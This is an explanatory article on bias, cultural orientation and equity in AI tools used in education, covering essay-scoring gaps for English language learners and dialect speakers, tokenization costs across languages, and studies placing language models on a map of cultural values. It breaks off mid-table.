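# Bias, cultural orientation and equity in AI tools used in education

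## What does it mean for an AI education tool to be biased?

Schools, universities and independent learners now use AI to mark essays, explain algebra, draft worksheets and identify the students most likely to fail. Such a tool is biased when it systematically treats or judges groups of learners differently in ways that its purpose does not justify. An essay scorer is biased if it gives one group lower marks for equally good essays, but a spelling checker is not biased just because it marks more errors in the work of weak spellers, since its purpose is to find those errors. Specialists in educational testing were documenting similar bias in exams in the 1960s, and researchers now apply several of their measures to AI.

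### The tools and who uses them

Automated graders score student work. E-Rater, for example, has scored essays on the GRE, a US test for admission to graduate school. Tutors and feedback tools set the next problem, offer a hint or comment on a draft. Generators of teaching material write lesson plans, quizzes and reading passages, mostly for teachers. AI-writing detectors estimate whether a person or a program wrote a text, and some teachers treat the estimate as evidence of cheating. Predictors and monitors use records and behaviour. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, for instance, flags school students at risk of dropping out, and other programs try to infer boredom or frustration from what a student does on screen. Students also study with general chatbots such as ChatGPT, with or without their school's involvement.

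Students now commonly use chatbots for schoolwork. Across the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, 46% of 15-year-old students use them at least weekly to help them learn, according to *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, which presents results from the OECD's international test of that age group. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that about one in five use them almost daily, and only 14% never or almost never use them for any of the schoolwork purposes in the questionnaire. In the United States, the Pew Research Center found that 54% of students aged 13 to 17 had used a chatbot for schoolwork, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). Pew's figure for 2024 was 26%, but that question covered only ChatGPT.

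Older students look similar. Dartmouth (2026) surveyed a weighted national sample of 1,003 US college students in September and found that 61% use AI to explain difficult concepts. About 79% had mostly taught themselves to use AI. It is therefore odd that researchers have tested these tools so little in self-directed learning, where the learner sets the goals, chooses the resources and judges the result.

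The best international figures on teachers' use of AI date from 2024 and are probably too low by now. On average across the OECD, 36% of teachers had used AI in their work. National figures ranged from about 75% in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates to under 20% in France and Japan, according to the OECD's *Teaching for today's world*. Among teachers who used AI, 64% had it generate lesson plans or activities and 26% used it to assess or mark student work, according to Education International's *Using Artificial Intelligence*. This means roughly one in ten of all teachers marked with AI. OECD (2025) reported that seven in ten teachers worried that AI makes plagiarism and cheating easier, which helps to explain the demand for detectors.

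All these surveys count tools that people choose to use. A dropout predictor or an essay scorer evaluates students who did not choose it and may not know it exists, so self-reports are a poor guide to how many students such tools affect.

### What a language model changes

Most of the newer tools use a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, including textbooks, essays, online forums and academic websites, according to *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, a review of 70 empirical studies (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025). The program repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the correct token more likely next time. Developers then train it further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that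 it follows instructions.

Developers train older scoring and prediction models on labelled cases, such as ten thousand essays with the marks that human raters gave them, or ten years of student records showing who graduated. Each model has one task, reproducing the mark or the outcome, and returns one number. If it goes wrong for some group, developers can check who was in the sample, which facts about them the model used, and whether the labels were fair.

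An LLM may not have been trained on any such sample for the task at hand. A teacher can ask a general chatbot to mark an essay from an assignment it wasn't trained on, and it will return a mark with a paragraph of comments and perhaps a model answer. The mark, the comments, their tone and the model answer can all shift with cues unrelated to the quality of the work. Delikoura and colleagues describe research in which prompts with male-associated names drew more confident or positive assessments than equivalent prompts with female-associated names. The two families also overlap. A developer can fine-tune an LLM, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for one task. A model fine-tuned on marked essays can reproduce the faults of the people who marked them as well as those of its original training text.

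### Three questions that often run together

The field's usual starting point is *Algorithmic Bias in Education*, a review by Baker and Hawn, two researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. They gathered the scattered evidence on which groups of students educational algorithms serve worse. They found that "bias" was often poorly defined, citing a survey of 146 papers on language technology in which many authors did not explain how a system was biased or what harm would follow. For their review, Baker and Hawn defined bias narrowly as a model performing substantially better or worse for one group than for another, which was also what nearly all the published research in education had measured.

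This definition is workable but leaves a good deal out. Baker and Hawn wrote before ChatGPT existed, mostly about dropout predictors, essay scorers and detectors of student emotion, and they set aside the design of the learning activities around the algorithm. Their question is one of three to ask about tools that write and teach.

The first question, from Baker and Hawn, is whether the tool makes more errors for one group or treats its members worse. In 2020, the UK's exam regulator used a set of formulas to assign grades. The formulas gave worse grades to students in state-funded schools, and gave students in smaller independent schools better grades than their teachers had predicted. People wrote those formulas by hand, so bias of this kind does not depend on machine learning. Baker and Hawn call such cases allocative harm, where a group loses an opportunity or a resource. They distinguish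 it from representational harm, where a system depicts a group in a demeaning way or leaves it out.

An AI tool also has a cultural orientation, meaning the values, examples, language norms and ideas of good teaching that its output takes for granted. An AI history tutor might make no factual errors and still explain every idea through American examples. An error count would not detect this. Cultural orientation is not a fault in itself, since all teaching material reflects the culture that produced it. It becomes a problem when it fits some learners badly and neither they nor their teachers notice.

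Equity is a separate issue. It means that learners with different starting points get what they need to learn, and it can be lacking even when a tool makes equal errors for everyone. The PISA results suggest how. The OECD found that students who do not use AI for schoolwork tend to come from poorer backgrounds, and that disadvantaged students less often have lessons in which they must assess the quality of AI-generated information. The gap between students could therefore grow even if a chatbot answered all of them equally well.

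The answers can conflict. A tutor that gives simpler explanations to an English language learner (ELL), a student officially classed as still learning English, treats that student differently. This is equitable if the student needs simpler wording to understand the science, but biased if the tutor also lowers the level of the science. An audit, which compares a tool's behaviour across groups, can detect the difference in treatment, but to judge whether it is bias, someone still has to decide what the tool is for.

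### Measuring errors

The obvious way to measure how well a yes-or-no tool works for different groups is to calculate its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right, for each group. But accuracy can leave out most of what matters. Suppose a tool predicts dropout for two groups of 100 students, and 20 students in each group will drop out.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Future dropouts the tool flags | 18 | 6 |
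| Future dropouts the tool misses | 2 | 14 |
| Other students the tool wrongly flags | 16 | 4 |
| Other students the tool rightly leaves alone | 64 | 76 |
| **Accuracy** | **82%** | **82%** |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Share of dropouts missed | 10% | 70% |

The tool is equally accurate for both groups, but its false positive rate, the share of unaffected students it wrongly flags, is 16 out of 80 in group A and 4 out of 80 in group B. In group B, it also misses 14 of the 20 students who were going to leave.

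Which group is treated worse depends on what happens after a student is flagged. If flagged students get a counsellor and extra tuition, group B is losing help it needs. Baker, Hawn and Lee, who updated the earlier review in 2023, make the same point about dropout models. When a model finds fewer of the at-risk students in a group, many of them go without support, and when it flags too many others, it wastes their time at best. At worst the flag harms them. Whitmer and Beiting (2024), in *Modernizing AI Analysis in Education Contexts*, warn that a teacher who hears that a student is at risk may start treating that student differently and so help bring about the failure. In that case group A is treated worse. The same is almost certainly true with an AI-writing detector, where a false positive can lead to an innocent student being accused of cheating. A developer cannot simply equalize all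 of these measures across groups, because several of them conflict mathematically when the groups differ in how often the outcome occurs.

For scores on a scale, researchers need other measures, such as the standardized mean difference, which is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. For an automated grader, they usually subtract a group's average human score from its average machine score on the same essays, then divide by the standard deviation. Whitmer and Beiting give 0.15 as a common benchmark for possible machine bias, but add that developers of graders have little guidance on what to do once a gap exceeds it. If essay scores have a standard deviation of one point, the benchmark equals 0.15 of a point. A gap that size is too small to notice on one essay, but across thousands of essays it is enough to push a number of students below a pass mark. Some studies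 compare two groups' machine scores directly, without human scores, so the result mixes any bias in the tool with real differences in the essays.

Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement between two raters, here usually a machine and a person. Each disagreement counts by the square of its size, so a two-point gap weighs four times as much as a one-point gap. The measure is

kappa = 1 − (weighted disagreement observed) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance),

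which gives 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Vendors like to quote a single kappa for all students together. If a group makes up 3% of the sample, a grader can be badly out for that group and the overall figure will barely move, so the number is of use for fairness only when someone calculates it group by group.

Differential item functioning comes from exam design. The analyst matches students from two groups on ability and checks whether they have the same chance of answering a particular question correctly. Suppose a mathematics problem requires students to know how many quarts make a gallon. Students who grew up with litres will get it wrong more often than equally able classmates, so the question partly tests something other than mathematics. Exam boards have run such checks for decades, but Whitmer and Beiting wrote in 2024 that AI-based assessment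 had no comparable routine. Analysts commonly judge "equal ability" by the total score on the same test, so the method can miss a test that is unfair throughout.

### Two ways to run an audit

One way to test for bias is to change only the information the tool receives about the student. An auditor submits the same essay to an LLM many times, varying one line of the request, such as the writer's name or a note that the writer is Black, is an ELL, or attends a private school. Repetition is necessary because an LLM can give different answers to the same request. Since the essay stays the same, a consistent difference in the marks or comments must come from the changed line. This design is cheap, needs no private student data, and provides about the strongest causal evidence available in this field.

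An audit that changes only one line about the student can miss bias because real students differ in more than that line. Many Black Americans speak African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, and some of that grammar appears in students' writing. An LLM could ignore the word "Black" and still mark down the grammar. A scorer that never receives a name or description would pass such an audit automatically. A score gap found with one prompt may also shrink or grow with another. Delikoura and colleagues report that an LLM's tone and reasoning may shift when a user tells it to act as a teacher, and that first-person prompts often draw more emotional or biased answers than third-person ones.

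The alternative is to compare how the tool performs on the work of real students. Baker and colleagues reduce this to obtaining data on who the students are, then checking the model's performance for each group. This method can detect differences that arise in actual use, including those related to dialect, and it works equally well on an LLM and on a twenty-year-old scoring program. However, it does not reveal the cause of those differences. If a grader is harsher than human raters on one group's essays, the cause might be vocabulary, length, choice of topic or something nobody recorded.

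Testing a tool for bias also requires trustworthy data to compare its results against, and this is the harder problem. Baker and Hawn give the example of a model that predicts school violence from disciplinary records. If staff write up Black students for behaviour they overlook in others, the records are skewed, and a model that matches them perfectly will look fair. An essay-scoring tool will likewise look fair if it matches biased human marks.

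Schools may not hold the demographic data needed to check a tool for bias, or privacy rules may deny researchers access. Even where the data exist, some groups can be too small to assess. One study of college graduation that Baker and Hawn discuss covered more than 14,000 students, of whom 44 were indigenous, and the model's performance for them was too unstable to interpret. Whitmer and Beiting point out that most checks also assume two separate populations, whereas a student may be an English language learner, Black and poor all at once. Testing every combination soon leaves too few students in each to measure anything.

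## How do training data and design choices put some learners at a disadvantage?

Suppose a company builds a tool that marks short science answers from 13-year-olds and explains their mistakes. The tool is built on an LLM that another developer trained on text from the web. That developer chose which text to keep, how to split it into tokens, and whose idea of a good answer the model should follow. The company chooses which past marks the tool should imitate, what information about each student to give it, and where to set the cut-offs between marks. Any of these choices can put some students at a disadvantage, though the evidence is much stronger for some choices than for others.

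### What the training text contains

Most big AI developers do not publish their training text, so researchers study open collections that resemble it. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to search 12 such collections for African American English (AAE). It labelled between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in the general-purpose collections as AAE. The share was lowest, at 0.0009%, in a collection selected for educational value, which is a concern for anyone building a tool for schools.

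These figures are rough. The classifier learned to identify African American English (AAE) from tweets, and when native speakers checked a sample of the texts it had labeled AAE in one collection, they found no AAE features in more than half. Many of those texts were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The true share of AAE could be even lower, although the classifier must also have missed some.

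Filtering causes part of the shortage of African American English (AAE) in training data. Developers run automatic filters over web pages to remove text that is offensive, badly written or in the wrong language. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters, and 13 were more likely to remove AAE than the mainstream English of white Americans. The AAE that remains is also a poor sample of how people talk. In C4, a widely used collection, about 12% of the documents labelled AAE overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. Of the texts in which native speakers found AAE features, they judged 51% unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media.

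LLMs write African American English (AAE) poorly. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, had three models generate interviews with AAE speakers and compared the grammar with that of real interviews. Real speakers used "ain't" in 85 of every 10,000 sentences, while Gemma 2 used it in 254 and GPT-4o-mini in fewer than one. All three models underused the habitual "be", as in "he be doing too much", which means that he always does. The generated life stories heavily featured absent fathers, gangs and poverty. Training data is a plausible cause, but Dunlap and McCoy did not examine it. They also tested how well models write AAE, whereas a marking tool has to read it, which is a different skill.

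### How text becomes tokens

A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, gets its vocabulary from a sample of text. The usual method starts with single characters or bytes, merges the pair that most often occurs side by side into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, illustrate this with the phrase "she shakes shoes". The letters "s" and "h" merge first, then the space joins "sh", and then "e" and "s" merge. If the sample is mostly English, common English words end up as single tokens, while words from a language that is rare in the sample stay in fragments, sometimes single bytes.

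The University of New Mexico's *How LLMs read* (2026) gives token counts for one sentence in seven languages. The English version, "I would like to buy a train ticket to Tokyo, please," has eleven words. The Arabic version, "أريد أن أشتري تذكرة قطار إلى طوكيو لو سمحت," has nine words but needs many more tokens.

| Tokens needed | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 | 13 | 13 |
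| Mandarin | 15 | 12 | 14 |
| Russian | 28 | 14 | 27 |
| Arabic | 34 | 19 | 32 |

These gaps come more from the tokenizer's vocabulary than from the languages themselves. OpenAI's newer tokenizer has about 200,000 tokens, twice as many as GPT-4's, and the token count for Russian text fell by half. Mandarin does well on all three, probably because the web contains so much of it.

A larger test, on teaching material, gives results similar to those from the single sentence about a train ticket. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, translated 120 pieces of help for beginner Python programmers into five languages. With the newer OpenAI tokenizer, Arabic needed on average 1.44 times as many tokens as English, Bengali 1.56 times, Hindi 1.72 times, Tamil 2.09 times and Yoruba 2.37 times. Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet, so a non-Latin script cannot be the whole explanation.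 Its tone marks and the dots under some letters are probably rare in the tokenizer's vocabulary. Speakers of Bengali and Hindi reviewed the translations into those languages, but the Arabic, Tamil and Yoruba versions are machine translations checked only for obvious faults.

Providers charge by the token. At GPT-4o's May 2026 price of $2.50 per million input tokens, sending 1,000 of these short items costs 18 cents more in Yoruba than in English. No single student would notice that, but a free national tutoring service would pay more than twice as much in input charges for the same questions in Yoruba.

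The reduced amount of text that fits in the model may matter more. An LLM can take in only a fixed number of tokens at once (128,000 for GPT-4o). Roy and colleagues calculate that 128,000 tokens of Yoruba hold about as much content as 54,000 tokens of English, so an AI tutor working in Yoruba must drop the start of a conversation, or part of the textbook chapter, much sooner than one working in English. Replies in Yoruba also take longer, because the model produces them one token at a time.

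In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) ran 11 tokenizers on translated sentences and found that every African language tested needed more tokens than English with every tokenizer. With OpenAI's newer tokenizer, the number of tokens per word ranged from 1.35 times the English figure for Hausa to 8.92 times for Bambara in the N'Ko script, with Amharic at 7.36. Counting tokens per word exaggerates the gap for languages that fit more meaning into each word. Churchill and Skiena compared whole sentences with the same tokenizer and found that Amharic needed 5.91 times as many tokens as English, so a service that charges by the token would still charge nearly six times as much for the same content.

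A developer can avoid much of this disadvantage by choosing a different model. Google's Gemma 4, for example, cuts Amharic's token ratio per word from 7.36 to 2.47. Roy and colleagues warn that schools with poor internet connections may need a model that runs offline, and so face higher ratios. Bengali took about 4.5 times as many tokens as English on the downloadable models Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Those models are older, however, and the two tokenizers with the lowest average ratio for African languages in Somide's ranking belong to Gemma 4 and Llama 4, which are also downloadable.

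It is less clear whether poor tokenization also makes answers worse. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models on a multiple-choice knowledge test in 16 African languages. Accuracy was lower for languages with more tokens per word in all 50 combinations of model and subject, although only 12 of the 50 results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Somide found almost no correlation (0.04) for GPT-4o across 15 languages, though that is too few languages to rule out a moderate one. Wolof needs only 1.52 times as many tokens per word as English, yet GPT-4o's average accuracy was 37% in Wolof, compared with 59% in Amharic. A shortage of training text could also explain the pattern in *The Token Tax*, because it leads to both poor tokenization and poor answers. This shortage probably lowers accuracy more than the tokenization does.

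### Whose preferences the model learns

Many developers ask people to pick the better of two answers, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model scores the LLM's answers during further training, which makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. Developers publish little about who made the choices.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They then used software to rewrite the prompts and answers in African American English (AAE). Every model was worse at picking the preferred answer in the AAE version, by about four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. All 17 also scored answers in mainstream English higher than the same answers in AAE.

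The software may partly explain the second result, since AAE speakers had rated some of its output as only moderately natural. On 2,365 pairs of texts with both versions written by people, six reward models clearly favoured mainstream English and nine clearly favoured AAE. That test also has a weakness, because reward models are meant to score answers and these texts were not answers to any question. Still, it casts doubt on the claim that reward models generally disfavour AAE.

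Mire and colleagues also found that reward models favour replies in mainstream English even when the user writes in AAE. Some students may want mainstream English replies. Deas and colleagues cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied this way.

### How models answer and judge dialect

A student who types a question in dialect needs the same correct answer as anyone else. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used software to rewrite questions from three standard tests in six varieties of English: African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian, Singaporean and Southern. They left the answer options unchanged and gave the questions to Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini.

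The headline figure, a drop in accuracy of up to 20%, overstates the loss because it counts only the questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Gemma 2B got 34.1% right in both standard and Singaporean English, but the headline method gives a loss of 21.6 points. Gemma 2B was mostly guessing among four options, so rewording the questions turned some right answers wrong and about as many wrong answers right, and the headline method counts only the answers that became wrong.

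Across all the reworded questions, most drops in accuracy were small. On science exam questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 97.7% in standard English, 97.0% in African American English and 96.1% in Singaporean English. On MMLU, the scores were 71.5%, 69.2% and 68.7%. The MMLU score was lowest in Chicano English, at 65.4%, but the software had changed far fewer questions for that dialect, and those questions may have been harder.

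A few grammatical features caused much of the loss in accuracy, especially leaving out "is" (as in "she always studying"), saying "y'all", and using "it" where standard English has "there". Each of these three accounted for at least 45% of the accuracy lost on the questions it affected. Pan and colleagues note that other researchers found larger drops with African American English that people had written themselves. However, all three models tested are small or old, and current ones may well do better.

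The gaps are larger when models judge a piece of writing than when they answer it. Hofmann and colleagues had earlier found that LLMs attach more negative traits to writers of African American English (AAE), and that this bias persisted in larger models and after training on human feedback. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) took 2,019 tweets in AAE, each paired with a standard English version of the same message, and had three models rate every tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness.

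When the models rated the tweets separately, the standard versions did better on nearly every trait. The gap was among the largest for articulateness, at about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, and negligible for determination. When a model rated both versions side by side, most gaps grew, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. Naming the dialects in the prompt widened the side-by-side gaps further for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. Other versions of Llama, the third model, showed the side-by-side effect less consistently.

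A tool that ranks students' essays against each other could therefore penalize AAE more than one that marks each essay separately. However, Kondapally and colleagues used no student work, and these tweets were an extreme sample because a classifier had been 99.9% confident that they were AAE. School essays will usually contain much less dialect.

### Whose past marks count as correct

An AI tool that marks science answers needs examples of marked answers. If English language learners (ELLs) wrote only a small share of these examples, the tool might fail to recognize a correct idea in the way ELLs express it. The obvious precaution is to balance the examples.

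Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, tested how the mix of English language learners (ELLs) and other students in the training data affects automatic scoring. They used 21 questions from California's science test for eighth-graders, about 15% of whom were ELLs. Students had answered in a few words or sentences, and human raters had scored each answer 0, 1 or 2. For each question, the researchers fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on four different sets of answers: one only from ELLs, one only from other students, one with the natural mix, and one split evenly between the two groups. All four sets were the same size, so only the mix differed. They then tested every fine-tuned model on answers from the natural mix of students.

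The researchers measured how accurately the machine's marks matched the human marks. They also measured the mean score gap, which is the other students' average mark minus the average mark of English language learners (ELLs). If the gap is wider in the machine's marks than in the human marks, the machine has put ELLs further behind.

The questions fell into three groups by how much data they had. Six had about 30,000 answers from ELLs, five had about 1,000, and ten had about 200. (The paper's abstract swaps the six and the ten, but the reported statistics are possible only with ten questions in the group with the least data.) The table shows the median accuracy and, after the slash, the median score gap.

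| Training answers | About 30,000 from ELLs | About 1,000 from ELLs | About 200 from ELLs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | – / 0.54 | – / 0.33 | – / 0.49 |
| Natural mix | 93% / 0.54 | 82% / 0.34 | 76% / 0.47 |
| Half and half | 93% / 0.54 | 87% / 0.31 | 76% / 0.37 |
| ELLs only | 92% / 0.52 | 80% / 0.28 | 54% / 0.14 |
| Other students only | 93% / 0.55 | 82% / 0.34 | 74% / 0.43 |

When automated scorers were trained on 30,000 answers, the mix of answers from English language learners (ELLs) and other students hardly mattered. Even a scorer trained without any ELL answers produced a score gap between the two groups within about 0.01 of the gap in human ratings. With only 200 training answers, scorers trained on half or all ELL answers narrowed the gap significantly, while the scorer trained on the natural mix stayed close to the human raters. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend large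 training sets that keep the natural proportions.

The data don't quite support that advice. A narrower gap is an improvement only if the human raters had marked ELLs too harshly. The ELL-only scorer narrowed the gap while mis-scoring nearly half the answers, which is what would happen if it gave almost everyone the same mark. The half-and-half scorer may have marked ELLs more generously or other students more harshly, and Guo and colleagues say they cannot tell which. They also pooled accuracy across all students, which could hide a decline for ELLs.

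The middle group cannot support a finding of "no difference" in score gaps, because with only five questions, the test used to compare gaps cannot produce a p-value below 0.06, however large the differences are. The experiment does show fairly well that, for short science answers, having plenty of data made balance unimportant. The result could be different for essays, where the language itself earns marks.

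### Telling copied bias from added bias

All these comparisons treat the human marks as correct, so a scorer that copied the raters' bias would pass every check in the table. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wilson and Huang in which this seems to have happened. The automated writing scorer had no bias of its own against ELLs but reproduced the bias in the human scores.

A gap between two groups' machine marks can be split into three parts:

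machine gap = quality gap + copied bias + added bias.

The quality gap is the real difference in quality between two groups' work. Copied bias is the gap in human raters' scores minus the quality gap, and added bias is the gap in the machine's scores minus the gap in the raters' scores. If two groups write equally good answers, but raters score one group 0.3 points lower and the machine scores it 0.5 points lower, the machine has copied 0.3 points of bias and added 0.2. Added bias can also be negative, as in the experiment with 200 answers from ELLs, where the half-and-half scorer's added bias was about −0.12.

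The bias a machine adds is easy to measure because this requires only human and machine marks for the same answers. Measuring the bias it copies from human raters requires an estimate of quality that does not depend on those raters. Researchers can have several trained experts re-mark the answers without knowing who wrote them, or check whether the marks predict later results equally well for both groups, though later results may be biased too. The paired design of the dialect studies is a more precise test. Researchers correct an answer's grammar without changing its science, then have both people and the machine mark the two versions. If the human marks rise, the raters were penalising the grammar, and if the machine's marks rise by more, the machine has added to that penalty.

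An essay scorer trained on human marks can still add bias of its own. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) compares a conventional model, trained on past human scores, with GPT-4o-mini, which received only instructions. Among essays with the same human score, the trained model's results differed more between economically disadvantaged students and others. On one essay topic, the gap in error rates reached 0.83 (out of a maximum of 1) for essays with a score of 5, though there were probably few such essays, so that figure may be unstable. GPT-4o-mini also had a gap, of 0.25 at score 4. Because this method treats the human score as correct, all of these gaps are bias the models added, and the method cannot rule out that either model also copied human bias.

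### Student details and cut-offs

Giving a scoring tool background on each student can inflate marks, even when the developer intends to make them fairer. *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) compares human scores with those of two automated scorers, one that received only the essay and one that also received demographic details. The essay-only scorer tended to mark higher than people did, probably because it pulled low-scoring groups towards the overall average. Adding the demographic details inflated marks further, and the groups with the most inflation included students with disabilities, English language learners, and Black and Hispanic students. One essay that deserved a 2 got a 3, and a student whose mark is inflated in this way may miss out on help.

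Students' demographic details may still influence an AI tool when they are left out. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) describes earlier research on an essay scorer whose internal numbers contained information about the writers' demographic groups. The scorer could have picked this up from vocabulary, grammar or choice of examples.

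The last choice is where to put the cut-offs. Many scorers produce a decimal, and the developer might decide that anything from 1.5 upwards counts as a 2. Suppose the scorer rates one group's answers 0.1 too low. An answer that should get 1.9 falls to 1.8 and still earns a 2, but one that should get 1.55 falls to 1.45 and earns a 1. The harm therefore depends on how many students are close to a cut-off, which an average gap does not show.

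There is little direct evidence on cut-offs in education tools. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) reports larger gaps between groups than expected and suggests adjusting the cut-offs as a possible remedy, with particular concern for English language learners. Lowering a cut-off for everyone would help some students whom the scorer had underrated, but also raise the marks of others who had not earned it. Lowering it for one group would give different marks to students with the same raw score, which a school would find hard to explain to parents.

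## Whose culture do AI teaching materials and answers reflect?

Researchers can check a machine's marks against human marks, but there is no agreed correct answer for which country a word problem should be set in, or how far a lesson should encourage students to question authority. Many researchers have therefore measured an LLM's cultural orientation by giving it questions from international values surveys and comparing its answers with those of people in different countries. Others have examined the lessons, stories and problems that LLMs write, which takes longer but is closer to what students see.

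### Placing models on a map of values

The World Values Survey and the European Values Study ask the same questions of large samples of people in more than a hundred countries and territories. The Inglehart–Welzel map, a chart by two political scientists, is based on ten of these questions, which cover topics such as trust, happiness, the importance of God, respect for authority, and whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable. The map reduces each country's average answers to two coordinates. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of diversity. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular values.

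In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) gave the ten questions to OpenAI's models. By 2024 they had covered five, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. They told each model to respond as "an average human being", tried ten wordings of that instruction (one for GPT-3), averaged the answers and plotted the result among 107 countries and territories. Their measure of cultural bias is the straight-line distance between a model at (x₁, y₁) and a country at (x₂, y₂):

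distance = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²).

All five models' answers were culturally closest to those of English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. GPT-4o's cultural distance was 0.20 from Finland, 3.95 from Ghana and 4.10 from Jordan. The models' answers all tended towards self-expression values, and differed more in how traditional or secular they were.

Newer models and models from other countries lean the same way. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test with 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four small Chinese models. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including all four Chinese models, fell in the self-expressive half. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a systematic skew in models with downloadable weights.

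The Chinese results complicate the usual explanation that Western text dominates the training data. But Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English, and the same models might answer differently in Chinese. One of the two models they could not place was AceGPT, which its developers had trained further on Arabic text. It refused to answer the question about national pride.

### How far to trust the survey answers

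Critics object that an LLM's survey answers depend too much on how the researcher asks. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes a test that changed only whether the options began or ended with "very important" and whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text. Answers varied greatly, although neither change affects what the question means.

Nguyen and Ahmad put a number on the problem. They asked each question with 30 versions of the instruction, in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone, and also repeated one version ten times. For each model and question they then calculated

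noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across rewordings) / spread between models,

where each spread is a standard deviation. A ratio above 1 means that the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models. This happened in 49 of 117 usable combinations of model and question, or 42%. Tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, about as far as GPT-4o was from the average country in the study by Tao and colleagues. Not all the instability is so dramatic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings, but the standard deviation was only 1.2 points on a ten-point scale.

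The 42% figure compares noise with the differences between models, not between countries. If every model leaned West to the same degree, there would be almost no difference between them, and the ratio would be very large even if each model's answers barely varied. The result is a good reason not to call one model "more Finnish" than another. It weakens the finding that the models share a lean much less, especially since the friendly and combative tones pushed them, on average, even further towards self-expression and secular values.

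Defenders of these tests reply that models' scores may change while their ranking stays the same. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) reports that most models' scores remained highly correlated after the answer options were shuffled, although the levels shifted noticeably. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, make the same argument using 20 models and 225 short scenarios. Each scenario offers two defensible actions, one more obedient or religious and the other more emancipative (favouring personal choice) or secular. For the 11 models also tested in Russian, the English and Russian rankings had a correlation of 0.82.

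The role a model played made more difference. On average, the models took the emancipative or secular option 80% of the time when they judged someone else's behaviour, but only 57% when they acted for a user. The rankings from different roles had an average correlation of 0.65 on the scale from obedient to emancipative and 0.35 on the scale from sacred to secular. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at or near the top throughout, while some models in the middle moved by as many as 14 places.

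This reply answers only part of the objection. Didenko and colleagues did not reword their scenarios or vary the order of the options. The emancipative or secular action came second in about 92% of the scenarios where they could identify it, so a model that tended to pick the second option would look liberal. They tried both orders in a pilot and found no substantial effect, but kept no record of its size. No people took the test, so researchers can use it to rank models but not to show which country they resemble.

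Those cautions apply to the scenarios about education, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the second option 85% of the time and GPT-5 picked it 40% of the time. A school that switches chatbots may change the values in the advice its students get, as well as the quality.

### Telling a model whose culture to use

The simplest remedy is cultural prompting, or instructing a model to answer like a person from a particular country. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was an average person born and living in a given country, its mean distance from the real survey results fell from 2.42 to 1.57. For Jordan, it fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But the prompt failed to help for 29% of countries and territories, and it made the match much worse for some. GPT-4o's answers nearly matched Finland's survey results without the prompt, but were 2.43 away with it. For Taiwan, the distance grew from 2.40 to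 3.94.

The wording of the prompt matters a good deal. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, in seven languages and for 13 countries. They measured the gap between each model's answers and the distribution of people's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. With a plain question in English, the gap averaged between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much each prompt reduced the gap, and a negative number means it grew.

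| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, no country named | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from" the country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
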